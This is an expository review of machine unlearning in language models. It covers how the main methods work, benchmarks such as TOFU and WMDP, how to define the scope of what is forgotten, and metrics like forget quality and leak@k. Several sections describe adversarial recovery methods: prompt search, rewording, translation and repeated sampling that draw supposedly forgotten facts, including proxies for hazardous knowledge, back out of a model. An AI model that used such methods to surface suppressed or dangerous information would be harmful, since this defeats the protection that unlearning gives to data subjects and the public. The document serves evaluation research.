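# Hard and adversarial in-scope examples as a barrier to complete forgetting in language models

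## What unlearning is, and which inputs count as in scope

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen information, while keeping the rest of what it learned. The idea began with classifiers, in response to data-protection laws that give people a "right to be forgotten". It has since spread to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which are trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in enormous collections of text. Developers may turn to unlearning when a person asks a company to erase their details, when a publisher objects to a model that recites its novels, or when they don't want to release a model that could help someone build a weapon.

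A language model stores what it learned across billions of numerical weights, with no single entry holding a given fact. Training that stops the model from answering one question may not stop it from revealing the same information when someone rewords the question, asks for something that follows from the fact, or runs a program that searches for a prompt that works. Inputs like these distinguish a model that no longer answers the usual questions from one that has forgotten completely.

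### The model that never saw the data

A request to forget usually comes with a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. The model before the change is the base model, and the model after it is the unlearned model. The cleanest way to meet the request is to discard the base model and train a new one, the retain-only model, from scratch on everything except the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines unlearning as successful to the extent that the unlearned model behaves like the retain-only model. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same aim as a minimisation, in which a method should find, among all the output distributions it can produce, the one closest to the retain-only model's.

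A model that still reproduces the forget set is far from the retain-only target, and so is one that answers "I don't know" to everything. The retain-only model can still answer questions about the forgotten subject by guessing or by inferring from the data it was trained on. For example, it may get the nationality of an unfamiliar novelist right from her surname. An unlearned model that does the same has not leaked anything, because a leak is an output that reveals the forgotten information more than the retain-only model's output would.

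Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large language model from scratch without the text it should forget. Pretraining runs cover trillions of tokens, and Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that each new unlearning request would require another run. The developer must also find the text to leave out, which is difficult because what a model can recite about Harry Potter may come from the novels or from years of online discussion of them. Finding this text is even harder for outside auditors, who have no access to proprietary training data, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*.

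SISA, a family of training schemes, keeps the guarantee of full retraining but uses less compute. The developer splits the data into parts, saves copies of the weights during training, and restarts from a copy saved before the model saw any of the forget set. This works only if the developer set it up before training. For other existing models, unlearning means altering the finished weights in the hope of approximating the model that training without the forget set would have produced.

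### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, adjusting the weights to lower the probability of its text instead of raising it. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied it to chosen token sequences and reported little or no damage to the general ability of larger models. Zhang and colleagues later found that the weights keep moving until the model writes gibberish on every subject, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. This happens because the log-probability of the forget set's answers, which gradient ascent minimises, has no lower bound, and the updates from an example do not shrink once the model has stopped producing its answer.

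Negative preference optimization (NPO) modifies gradient ascent so that the updates from an example shrink as the model forgets it. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the base model gave it. Gradient ascent in effect minimises log r, while NPO minimises (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant. The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient of log r multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which equals 1 at the start, when r = 1, and approaches zero as r does. Examples that the model has already forgotten therefore have little effect on further updates. The name comes from direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers; NPO uses only the worse ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, and that the two methods coincide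 as β goes to zero. Developers often add a term to either method that rewards correct answers on the retain set.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text. RMU trains the model so that text about the unwanted subject produces activations close to a random vector, while harmless text produces nearly the same activations as before. Later layers then receive noise instead of information about the subject. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed RMU to remove dangerous scientific knowledge, as described in *The WMDP Benchmark*. RMU alters activations only within a small window of layers, according to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025).

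Model editing began as a way of correcting or updating single facts. Some editors locate the layers that carry a fact and rewrite them, and others train a small network to predict the right change to the weights. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, an editor that stores edits in a memory and leaves the weights unchanged. One small network predicts whether a new input falls under a stored edit, and if it does, a second network generates the answer in place of the base model. An editor can make a model forget a fact by replacing it with a refusal, but the method fits unlearning imperfectly because an editor normally starts from a known new answer, and in unlearning there is none.

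Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by their intended effect. Gradient ascent and NPO are intended to remove information, so that nobody could recover it from the weights without supplying it again. RMU is intended to suppress information, keeping it out of the model's answers while leaving it in the weights. The actual effect may differ from the intended one, and they review a growing body of work which suggests that gradient ascent, too, may do little more than suppress information.

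### Two question sets

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, addressed the lack of a retain-only model by using invented information. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictitious authors, each as 20 question-answer pairs, and trained existing models further on all 4,000 pairs. Because no pretraining text mentions these people, the experimenter knows exactly where the model learned about them and can produce a retain-only model with a short training run that leaves some of them out. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 fictitious authors. Questions about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and the world at large are used to measure damage to knowledge increasingly distant from the target.

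Such a design can easily go wrong. In the first draft of the data, GPT-4 had little guidance and gave most of the authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". A model could have guessed much of this without reading the biographies. The final version specifies each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

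WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has a harder target. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) counts 1,273 questions in the biosecurity part alone. To avoid publishing dangerous material, Li and colleagues wrote questions about its precursors, neighbours and components, had at least two experts from different organisations check each one, and screened out sensitive content. Accuracy on the questions is a proxy for hazardous knowledge. After unlearning, it should fall towards 25%, the rate expected from guessing, while accuracy on general tests holds up. There is no retain-only model to compare with. The knowledge to be forgotten also has no list of contents, so WMDP's makers had to decide where general biology ends and the part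 worth removing begins.

### The idea of scope

That decision concerns what Liu and colleagues call the unlearning scope. They borrow the idea from model editing, where Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit changes. If the edit is that Boris Johnson is the UK prime minister, the scope includes rewordings of the question of who is prime minister, "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and a true-or-false question about Theresa May. A hard in-scope example is an in-scope input that takes some reasoning to connect with the edit. A hard out-of-scope example looks as if it is covered by the edit but is not. For example, one of Mitchell and colleagues' edits concerns the class of USS Lawrence, and the hard out-of-scope question is about USS Sumner.

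The definition needs adjusting for unlearning, because an edit changes what the model should treat as true and forgetting does not. Making a model forget who the prime minister is doesn't change who holds the office. For unlearning, an in-scope input is any input whose correct answer depends on the information to forget. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) add in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that editing requires tracing the consequences of the changed fact, while unlearning also requires finding the premises from which a model could rebuild the forgotten fact. For example, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it from the names of their parents.

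To test hard in-scope examples, Liu and colleagues propose paraphrases of what the model should forget and multi-hop questions, which require it to combine two or more facts. They also call for hard out-of-scope examples, such as questions on econometrics after a model has unlearned economics. Without these, a model could pass even if it could no longer answer questions on any related topic.

Research on model editing gives some evidence about how near an input must be to the target to be hard. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) compares two kinds of question that an edit should not affect. The editing method SERAC scored 89.3 for preserving the base model's behaviour on questions about a neighbouring subject, but only 33.1 on questions about the same subject that were unrelated to the edit, probably because its classifier had learned to react to the subject's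 name.

### Hard inputs and adversarial inputs

A hard in-scope example is an input that an ordinary user might type with no ill intent. A person or program finds an adversarial in-scope example by trying many inputs on the unlearned model and keeping those that bring out the information. The two differ in how the input came about, not necessarily in how it reads, since a search can produce a string of nonsense or a polite question in plain English.

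In practice, hard in-scope examples and attacks are not always distinct. Liu and colleagues say that testing on hard in-scope examples fits naturally with "worst-case" or "adversarial" evaluation, and they mention models that forget in English but still answer in another language. A question in Welsh is ordinary when a Welsh speaker asks it, but it is an attack when someone has tried forty languages to find one that works. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, list query rewriting among the "recovery attacks", along with changes to how the model picks its words and to its weights. A paraphrase is therefore an attack in their grouping but a hard example in Liu and colleagues'.

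It seems better to distinguish inputs by how the tester chose them, because fixing questions in advance and searching for inputs that work support different conclusions. Hard questions fixed before the test let the tester estimate how often users who ask such questions would get the information. A search shows that at least one input works, but the success rate among the inputs it kept mostly measures how well the search worked. A tester who writes fifty paraphrases and reports the one that worked has done a search by hand. Altering the weights is different from both because it supplies no input. It can provide evidence about whether the model still contains the information.

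### One fact, sorted

In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) use the example that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles (now King Charles). They count as in scope the direct question, the question using an alias, the reversed question and the question about the son's birthday. The table adds three neighbours.

| Question | Does the correct answer depend on the fact? | Verdict |
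|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of Prince Charles? | Yes, the question asks for the fact itself | In scope |
| Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? | Yes, this is the same man under his full name | In scope, hard |
| Who is the father of Prince William? | Yes, from the other end of the relation | In scope, hard |
| When is Prince Charles's son's birthday? | Yes, together with William's date of birth | In scope, hard |
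| When is Prince William's birthday? | No | Out of scope, hard |
| Who is the son of Princess Anne? | No | Out of scope, hard |
| Who is the father of Prince Harry? | Not by itself, but the answer helps to rebuild the fact | Disputed |

The two birthday questions have the same answer, but only the first is in scope, because answering it depends on the forgotten relation. The second names William directly, so an unlearning method that erases his date of birth along with his parentage removes too much.

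The example is also slightly flawed because Charles has two sons. "Prince Harry" is a correct answer to the direct question, and a September date is a correct answer to the question about the son's birthday, but neither reveals anything about William. The reversed question has only one right answer, so it is a clearer test, even though its wording is further from that of the fact.

The remaining question is who Harry's father is. Nobody asked the model to forget that Charles is Harry's father, and a test of over-forgetting might well include the question. But a model that retains both this fact and the fact that William and Harry are brothers can infer that Charles is William's father.

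### Which facts imply which

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, make the dispute precise using the deductive closure of the retained facts. This closure contains the base model's facts that remain after unlearning, plus everything that follows from them under a fixed list of rules. A method deeply unlearns a fact if the fact is absent from the closure. If the model has lost the fact but the closure still contains it, the unlearning is superficial. In the royal case, the relevant rule is that the brother of a man's child is also that man's child.

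To block the derivation, a method must remove either Harry's parentage or the brotherhood, and the definition does not specify which. Wu and colleagues looked for minimal sets of facts to remove, meaning sets where putting any fact back would restore the derivation. They used an invented network of 100 people with 400 family relations and 48 rules. For more than half of the facts, their algorithm found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. Wang, Niu and colleagues weight each supporting fact by the model's confidence in it, then remove the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every path they found. That is a policy about which facts to sacrifice, and another party might prefer to protect facts about people who never asked for anything to be forgotten.

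The rules also require judgement. Wu and colleagues' rule that a husband's child is also his wife's child fails for stepchildren, and their rule about brothers fails for half-brothers. A tester who admits only strict entailments will draw a smaller scope than one who admits anything that makes the right answer likely, and the limits of the larger scope may be hard to define. Published standards differ accordingly. Qian and colleagues contrast faithful unlearning, which covers the target and its semantically connected variants, with deep unlearning and with their own standard, which also requires that recovery attacks fail to retrieve the information.

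The choice of which inputs are in scope also affects what the retain-only model should be trained on. Suppose the forget set contains only the sentence about William and Charles. A model trained without that sentence has still been trained on text about Harry, and may infer who William's father is. If the unlearned model does so equally well, its answer is not a leak, because it reveals no more than the retain-only model does, although the unlearning was superficial in Wu and colleagues' sense. To count that answer as a leak, a tester has to move one of the supporting facts into the forget set and compare with a model trained without that fact as well. The tester has to decide this before asking any questions, because a tester who decides after reading the outputs can explain away almost any awkward answer as a legitimate inference.

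### A claim about every input

Once the scope is fixed, complete forgetting means that no input inside it produces a leak. This includes inputs that nobody has written down, and there is no obvious limit to the possible rewordings, languages and chains of inference. Even careful definitions require less than this. Wang, Niu and colleagues state a "complete objective", under which unlearning must weaken every supporting path verified in the base model, but they concede that finding all the related knowledge in a model is infeasible.

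A model can pass many tests without adding much evidence that it has forgotten. Maini and colleagues warn that an unlearning algorithm may change the outputs only around a particular query. If so, a thousand questions worded like the forget set would all pass for the same reason. Even for a single input, one pass is not conclusive, because chatbots usually generate replies with some randomness, and an answer missing from the first reply may appear in the fiftieth. No finite number of passes proves complete forgetting, but one genuine leak refutes it, however good the average score. A leak is genuine if the prompt did not supply the answer and the model did not reach it by a lucky guess.

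## Setting up the test: what to compare with and how to count a leak

To interpret an unlearned model's answer, the tester has to ask the base model and a retain-only model the same question. The base model's answer shows whether there was anything to forget. If the base model could not name the occupation of a fictitious author's mother, the unlearned model's failure to name it is not evidence of forgetting, and the tester should leave the question out of the count. The retain-only model's answer shows how well a model can do without having seen the forget set.

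A model that has never seen the facts to be forgotten can still score well above zero on questions about them. Maini and colleagues scored answers about fictitious authors by how many words they shared, in order, with the right answers. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.36 before training on the biographies and 0.98 after. The 0.36 comes from names repeated from the question, stock phrases and luck. Forgetting should therefore bring the score down to about 0.36, not to zero.

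A model can even produce the exact fact by luck. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked several models which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer, from a news article, is 669. A model retrained without the forget set gave that number in at least one of 64 attempts, presumably because a number close to 666 is an easy guess.

Leaving out the retain-only model can move a method from last place to first. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on the fictitious authors. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, came first when methods were ranked on forgetting and general usefulness, but last when closeness to the retain-only model was also scored. GradDiff's forgetting score was 0.97 and the retain-only model's was 0.31, so GradDiff had made the right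 answers far less likely than they would be for a model that had never learned them.

Comparing with a single retain-only model may also mislead, because two such models trained with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer. If the tester can train several, the spread in their probabilities shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

### When there is no retain-only model

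In most real cases, nobody has a retain-only model. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* that a developer who had one would not need to unlearn anything. The best substitute depends on when the model learned the information.

If the model learned the material to be forgotten during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), the tester can use the model from before fine-tuning as a substitute for a retain-only model, one trained without that material. Using a statistical test, Maini and colleagues could not distinguish the original Llama-2-7B from retain-only models on the forget set. The substitute is imperfect because fine-tuning on the retain set also changes how a model answers questions it has never seen. Miao and colleagues correct for this with a validation set of similar questions that were not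 used in fine-tuning. They measure how far the unlearned model and the original model differ on those questions, treat the difference as the effect of the retained data, and adjust the original model's results on the forget set accordingly. The correction assumes that fine-tuning shifts answers to both sets of questions in much the same way.

Forgetting is harder to test for information learned in pretraining, because no earlier version of the model lacks only that information. A tester can instead compare the model's accuracy with the rate expected from guessing, as WMDP does with its 25% baseline, or with how often the model guesses correctly on similar questions about invented people. Neither comparison shows how much the model could infer about the real subject from the rest of its training text.

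### Scores for a single answer

ROUGE-L recall measures overlap with a reference answer by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps, and dividing its length by the number of words in the reference. The score is easy to compute, but it gives every word the same weight. Miao and colleagues illustrate the problem with the reference "The author of the Harry Potter series is J.K. Rowling." An output that only replaces the name with "Jhon" shares eight of the ten words and scores 0.8, while "J.K. Rowling is their author" reveals the fact but scores 0.2.

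Length-normalized answer probability does not require the model to write anything. For a question q and an answer a of |a| tokens, it is

P(a | q)^(1/|a|),

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. Without the exponent, long answers would look unlikely merely because they are long. A ten-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of only 0.35, but a normalized probability of 0.9. This score can reveal knowledge that ROUGE misses, since a model may write a wrong answer while giving the right one nearly the same probability as before unlearning.

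The truth ratio compares the right answer with wrong ones. Training on the forget set raises the probability of the exact wording used there, so Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each right answer and write five false answers in the same format. For example, the paraphrase might give an author's primary genre as historical fiction and a false answer might give it as romance. If ã is the paraphrase and w stands for a false answer,

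truth ratio = average over w of P(w | q)^(1/|w|), divided by P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|).

A model that assigns the false answers an average probability of 0.2 and the paraphrased true answer a probability of 0.8 has a truth ratio of 0.25. A model with no information about the answer should have a ratio nearer 1, though some false answers are less plausible than the truth.

Published truth ratios are not always comparable because papers use different formulas. *GUARD* (2025) takes the geometric mean of the false answers' probabilities instead of the ordinary average. Dorna and colleagues divide the paraphrase's probability by the sum of the paraphrase's and the false answer's probabilities, so in their version a higher number means more knowledge.

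### What forget quality can and cannot detect

TOFU's main score, forget quality, asks whether the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set look like the retain-only model's. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each model, let F(x) be the fraction of questions with a truth ratio of at most x. The test finds the largest vertical gap between the two curves,

D = max over x of |F_unlearned(x) − F_retain-only(x)|,

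and converts it to a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of truth ratios came from the same distribution. Forget quality is this p-value, or in some papers its logarithm. On the 400 questions about 20 authors, the base model and a retain-only model gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the test easily separates a model that knows the facts from one that does not. The score remains in use: *TULIP* (2026) reports it both for TOFU and for a set of questions about contracts between companies.

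A high p-value means only that the test detected no difference, though Maini and colleagues interpret it as strong forgetting. The smallest difference the test can detect depends on the number of questions. With n questions for each model, the gap is significant at the 5% level only if D exceeds 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is about 0.30 for the task of forgetting two authors (n = 40) and about 0.10 for 20 authors (n = 400).

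Suppose an unlearned model and a retain-only model have identical truth ratios on 40 questions. If the unlearned model then recovers full knowledge of 11 answers, its curve changes by at most 11/40, or 0.275, so it still passes. With 400 questions, it could know 38 answers and pass. *TULIP*'s contract task has 20 questions to forget, so the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.43. A low p-value is therefore good evidence against forgetting, but a high one from a small test is little evidence about whether any particular fact was forgotten. The simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried failed even the 40-question version, with p-values no higher than 0.01.

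Even with more questions, a leak on one question can offset an unusually poor result on another, because the test compares the overall distributions of truth ratios and ignores which question produced which ratio. A model that writes gibberish can also score well, because it may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities and so have truth ratios like those of an ignorant model. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and pair forget quality with a separate measure of general usefulness. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality also changes markedly depending on whether the tester scores the original answers or the paraphrases.

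### Which scores track knowledge

Dorna and colleagues tested how well the scores distinguish models that have learned a set of facts from models that have not. They trained 30 models on data that included the facts about 20 fictitious authors and 30 on data that did not. To make the task harder, they varied the learning rate, the length of training and the form of the data, sometimes presenting the facts as paraphrased answers or biographies. They then calculated each score's faithfulness, the probability that a randomly chosen model that had learned the facts would score higher than a randomly chosen one that had not. Faithfulness is 1 for a score that always ranks the two correctly and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

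They also measured the scores' robustness on about 400 unlearned models. They penalized a score if it rose when they stored the weights at lower precision, which adds no information. They also penalized it if it rose faster in an unlearned model than in a retain-only model during brief training on the forget set, since a faster rise suggests that the score had missed remaining knowledge.

Extraction strength, which measures how much of the right answer the model can complete after being given the beginning, had the best overall score, 0.85. Exact memorization, the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the preceding ones, came second with 0.80. The truth ratio had the highest faithfulness, 0.95, but scored only 0.43 for robustness to further training, which lowered its overall score to 0.73. ROUGE scored 0.70 overall and 0.79 for faithfulness, so it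 ranked roughly one in five pairs of models in the wrong order. The comparison covered 12 metrics and did not include forget quality.

These results are a reason to prefer extraction strength or the truth ratio to ROUGE, but they cover only one question set and one model with one billion weights. The faithfulness figures come from models that had either learned the facts or never seen them, which are easier to tell apart than models that have forgotten facts and models that only suppress them. A score based on answers, however well designed, will also miss any information the model holds that never affects its answers.

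### One answer or many

Most published tests take one answer per question using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. This makes a test easy to repeat, but it doesn't test the random sampling that chatbots normally use. A model that leaks a fact in 1% of independent samples may not leak it in its greedy answer, yet the chance of at least one leak in 100 samples is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

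Patil, Hase and Bansal study how to extract deleted facts from a model's weights. They count an attack as successful if the right answer appears anywhere in a set of at most B candidates, which may be sampled answers or come from some other procedure. Attack success within B candidates is the share of facts for which the attack succeeds.

Three situations justify crediting an attacker who does not know which candidate is right. Someone guessing a password can try each candidate until one works or the system locks them out. Someone with a list of possible home addresses can write to all of them without finding out which was correct. A person who has asked for their data to be erased knows the right answer, and may reasonably demand that it not appear on any such list. The value of B should reflect the situation, for example the number of attempts that a login page allows. A larger B also makes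 a lucky hit more likely. Twelve different candidates for an author's birth month will always include the right one, even if the model has never seen the biography.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a related measure for repeated sampling. They score each answer between 0 and 1 for how fully it reveals the fact, and define leak@k as the expected value of the highest score among k independent samples. If the score can only be 0 or 1, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks. To estimate it, they draw 200 answers per question and calculate what share of all possible groups of k answers would contain a leak. If c of n answers leak, this share is

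1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 leaks in 200 answers, for example, leak@8 is about 34%. Using all 200 answers gives a steadier estimate than drawing eight and looking at the worst.

In their main experiment, Reisizadeh and colleagues tried to make a one-billion-weight Llama model forget 20 fictitious authors. They used a second model to check whether each response implied the correct answer. The table gives some of their averages over all questions, with the least restricted sampling settings they tried. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and LoUK is another recent method.

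| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retain-only model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but comparison with the two controls gives a more mixed picture. The retain-only model reaches 0.622 with 128 samples, so much of the rise in every row must come from lucky guesses or mistakes by the judging model. NPO does leak on average. Its score exceeds the retain-only model's by about a third of the gap between the base and retain-only models with one sample, and by nearly half of it with 128. BLUR-NPO scores below the retain-only model at every sample count, so its average gives no evidence of a leak in the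 sense used here, although individual questions could still leak. LoUK scores far below the retain-only model with one sample and almost the same with 128, a change that a test with single answers would miss.

The sampling settings matter as much as the number of samples. Temperature controls how evenly probability is spread over the possible tokens, and top-p sampling restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. At p = 0.2, leakage hardly grew with more samples, even at a high temperature, but at p = 1 it grew even at a low temperature. Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that unlearning often lowers the probability of only the first revealing token. If sampling still picks that token, the model completes the rest of the fact with high confidence. A tester should therefore use the settings users will have, or the loosest available if users can change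 them.

### What averages hide

An average leak rate of 1% per sample can describe very different models. In one model, each of 100 facts may leak in 1% of samples. In another, one fact may leak in every sample while the other 99 never leak. After 100 samples per fact, the first model will have exposed about 63 facts and the second only one, but the person whose fact always leaks has had no protection. The tester therefore has to keep a separate record for each fact.

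The average leak rate across different wordings of a question can understate how often at least one of them exposes the fact. Suppose a tester asks for one fact in eight ways, and each wording leaks it 20% of the time. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one wording leaks the fact is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. If the wordings always succeed or fail together, it is still 20%. Real wordings probably fall somewhere in between, so the tester should count how often at least one of the eight works instead of calculating it from the average. The tester should also try all eight wordings on the retain-only model. If that model guesses correctly 5% of the time on each wording, and the results are independent, it will produce the fact at least once in about 34% of eight-wording tests.

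Research on membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data, shows that a test can work much better when it treats each example separately. For unlearning, the test has to distinguish an example that the model learned and then unlearned from one that it never saw. A population test applies the same rule to all examples, such as a cutoff on how well the model predicts them. This works poorly because a model can predict a plain sentence well without having seen it, and may still predict a strange one poorly after training on it. A per-example test sets a separate rule for each example, using many models that unlearned it and many that never trained on it.

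In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) compared population tests with per-example tests on image classifiers. They trained 256 classifiers on random halves of a standard image collection and applied each unlearning method to 40 forget sets per classifier. For the two methods that seemed to work best, the strongest population test was right less than 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The per-example test's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large.

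They found a similar gap in Google's language model PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions plus 300 examples of their own (random strings, invented private details, and false or hostile answers), then tried to make it unlearn one group at a time. With a method that continues training on only the retained data, the per-example test's accuracy never fell below 80%, except for the random strings. These were hardest to identify after two passes through the data, but became easy to identify again as unlearning continued.

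This does not mean anyone could extract the private details from the model. An unlearned example can also stand out because the model now finds it unnaturally hard to predict, which reveals that the example was once in the training data but not its contents. Per-example testing takes a lot of computation; the PaLM 2 experiment involved 2,400 models. A tester with only a few retain-only models can still compare results question by question, but with less certainty about each one.

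In the image experiments, most methods made the forgotten images harder to identify overall, but every method left some images easier to identify than before unlearning. An average over the forget set would hide this, and even the owner of a more exposed image would see an improvement.

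## Writing the hard questions: rewording, aliases, reversals, inference and translation

A forget set usually words each fact in only one way. To write hard questions about a fact, the tester first breaks it into a subject, a relation and an object, for example *Frankenstein*, author, Mary Shelley. Most kinds of hard question change how one of these parts appears or link another fact to the subject or object.

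| Kind | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Who wrote *Frankenstein*? | Mary Shelley |
| Paraphrase | Which novelist came up with the story of *Frankenstein*? | Mary Shelley |
| Alias | Who wrote *The Modern Prometheus*? | Mary Shelley |
| Reversed relation | Which novel did Mary Shelley publish in 1818? | *Frankenstein* |
| One-hop inference | Who was the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*? | Mary Wollstonecraft |
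| Multi-hop inference | Which treatise did the mother of the author of *Frankenstein* publish in 1792? | *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* |
| Mixed | Who wrote *Frankenstein*, and who wrote *Dracula*? | Mary Shelley (to forget), Bram Stoker (to keep) |
| Translation | Wer hat *Frankenstein* geschrieben? | Mary Shelley |

In the table, as in some papers, "one-hop" means one step beyond the forgotten fact. Other papers count every fact in the chain, which makes the plain question single-hop and both questions about Shelley's mother multi-hop.

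### Checking the questions before the test

Each question needs exactly one right answer. Mary Shelley wrote several novels, so the reversed question has to give the year to identify one of them. Qian and colleagues automated this kind of check when they had GPT-4o write multi-hop questions from pairs of facts. A second model split each question back into single facts, and the researchers discarded any question whose facts did not match the original pair. They also removed questions with several acceptable answers, such as "Name a country associated with this person".

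They told GPT-4o never to name the bridge, the item that links the two facts. In the question about the mother of *Frankenstein*'s author, the bridge is Mary Shelley. If the question named her, a model that had forgotten who wrote the novel could still answer it.

The tester should also ask "Who was Mary Shelley's mother?" as a control. If the unlearned model can't answer it, failure on the longer question about the mother of *Frankenstein*'s author doesn't show that the model has forgotten who wrote the book, because it may have forgotten who Shelley's mother was instead. The tester should put every hard question to the base model too, since it may know who wrote *Frankenstein* and still fail the reversed or German version of the question. The tester should finalize the set before trying any of it on the unlearned model, because keeping only the questions that work on that model would turn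 the test into a search for successful questions.

Facts about famous subjects appear to be harder to remove than facts about obscure ones, and removing them seems to do more damage to related knowledge, especially in larger models. TOFU's fictitious authors are obscure, since the models learned about them only from a short fine-tuning run. A method that works on them may therefore fail on a celebrity. A test of real-world knowledge should include both well-known and little-known facts and report the results for each separately.

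### Rewording in UGBench

Wang and colleagues built UGBench to test whether unlearning extends beyond the wording in the forget set. It covers 13 methods and two models, Phi-1.3B and LLaMA2-7B. Nine of the methods are versions of gradient ascent, NPO and DPO, each used alone and with two different terms that protect the retained answers. DPO here trains the model to answer "I don't know". The task vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original model's weights. WHP and ULD use a second model to lower the probability of the forgotten answers. The last method is only a prompt telling the model to behave as if it had never known about the subject.

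The questions come from three sources. TOFU supplies rephrased versions of its questions about fictitious authors. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase 50 questions about Harry Potter. The remaining questions come from ZsRE, a model-editing dataset, and consist of 73 alias questions, 96 reversed questions and 259 one-hop questions to forget.

The table shows the length-normalized probability (%) that LLaMA2-7B assigned to the correct answer when the task was to forget 10 of the 200 fictitious authors.

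| Model | Original questions | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retain-only model | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Prompt only | 90.2 | 64.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 84.4 | 61.5 |
| DPO with retain training | 87.1 | 65.4 |
| Task vectors | 78.7 | 59.8 |
| WHP | 80.7 | 53.4 |
| ULD | 97.8 | 64.0 |

The main failure in these figures is that the models had forgotten little. None of the 13 methods brought the probability of the right answer on the original questions below 78%, compared with 15% for the retain-only model. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods typically erase only the exact expressions in the forget set, but the figures don't support that. A model that had forgotten only the exact wording would give the right answer a higher probability on the rephrased questions than on the originals. With all 13 methods, the probability was lower on the rephrased questions.

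Most of the drop in scores on the rephrased questions probably has nothing to do with unlearning. The prompt-only model has the base model's weights, and its score still drops by 26 points when the wording changes, compared with 23 points after gradient ascent. The base model learned each answer right after one particular question, and gives it less probability after a different one. This comparison is rough because the prompt also has some effect. The base model's scores on both sets of questions, without the prompt, would show the effect of rewording alone.

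The weak unlearning is partly due to the set-up. Each method ran for five passes through the forget set, and Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates to keep the models about equally useful on other questions. Stronger unlearning might have lowered the scores on both sets, or only on the original one, which would be a failure to generalize that this experiment couldn't have detected. Wang and colleagues' own method, PERMU, comes closer to the target with 39% and 30%, but these are still more than twice the retain-only scores.

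Individual answers provide some better evidence for Wang and colleagues' claim. After ULD, the model wrongly answered "travelogue" when asked what genre the fictitious Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is most known for, but correctly answered French literature when asked for which genre he is best recognized. This looks like a failure to generalize, though it is a single question. Wang and colleagues also measured the probability of a paraphrased right answer in the task of forgetting two authors. Rewording the question raised this probability by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points for DPO, task vectors, WHP and ULD, which fits their claim but is a very small effect.

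Testers should show that a model has forgotten the answers to the plain questions before drawing any conclusion about hard ones. The tester compares the unlearned and retain-only models on the plain question about each fact, sets aside the facts that still leak, and counts how many of the others leak on a hard question. A leak on a fact that was set aside still counts as a failure to forget, but it isn't evidence that the hard question was harder to defend against than the plain one.

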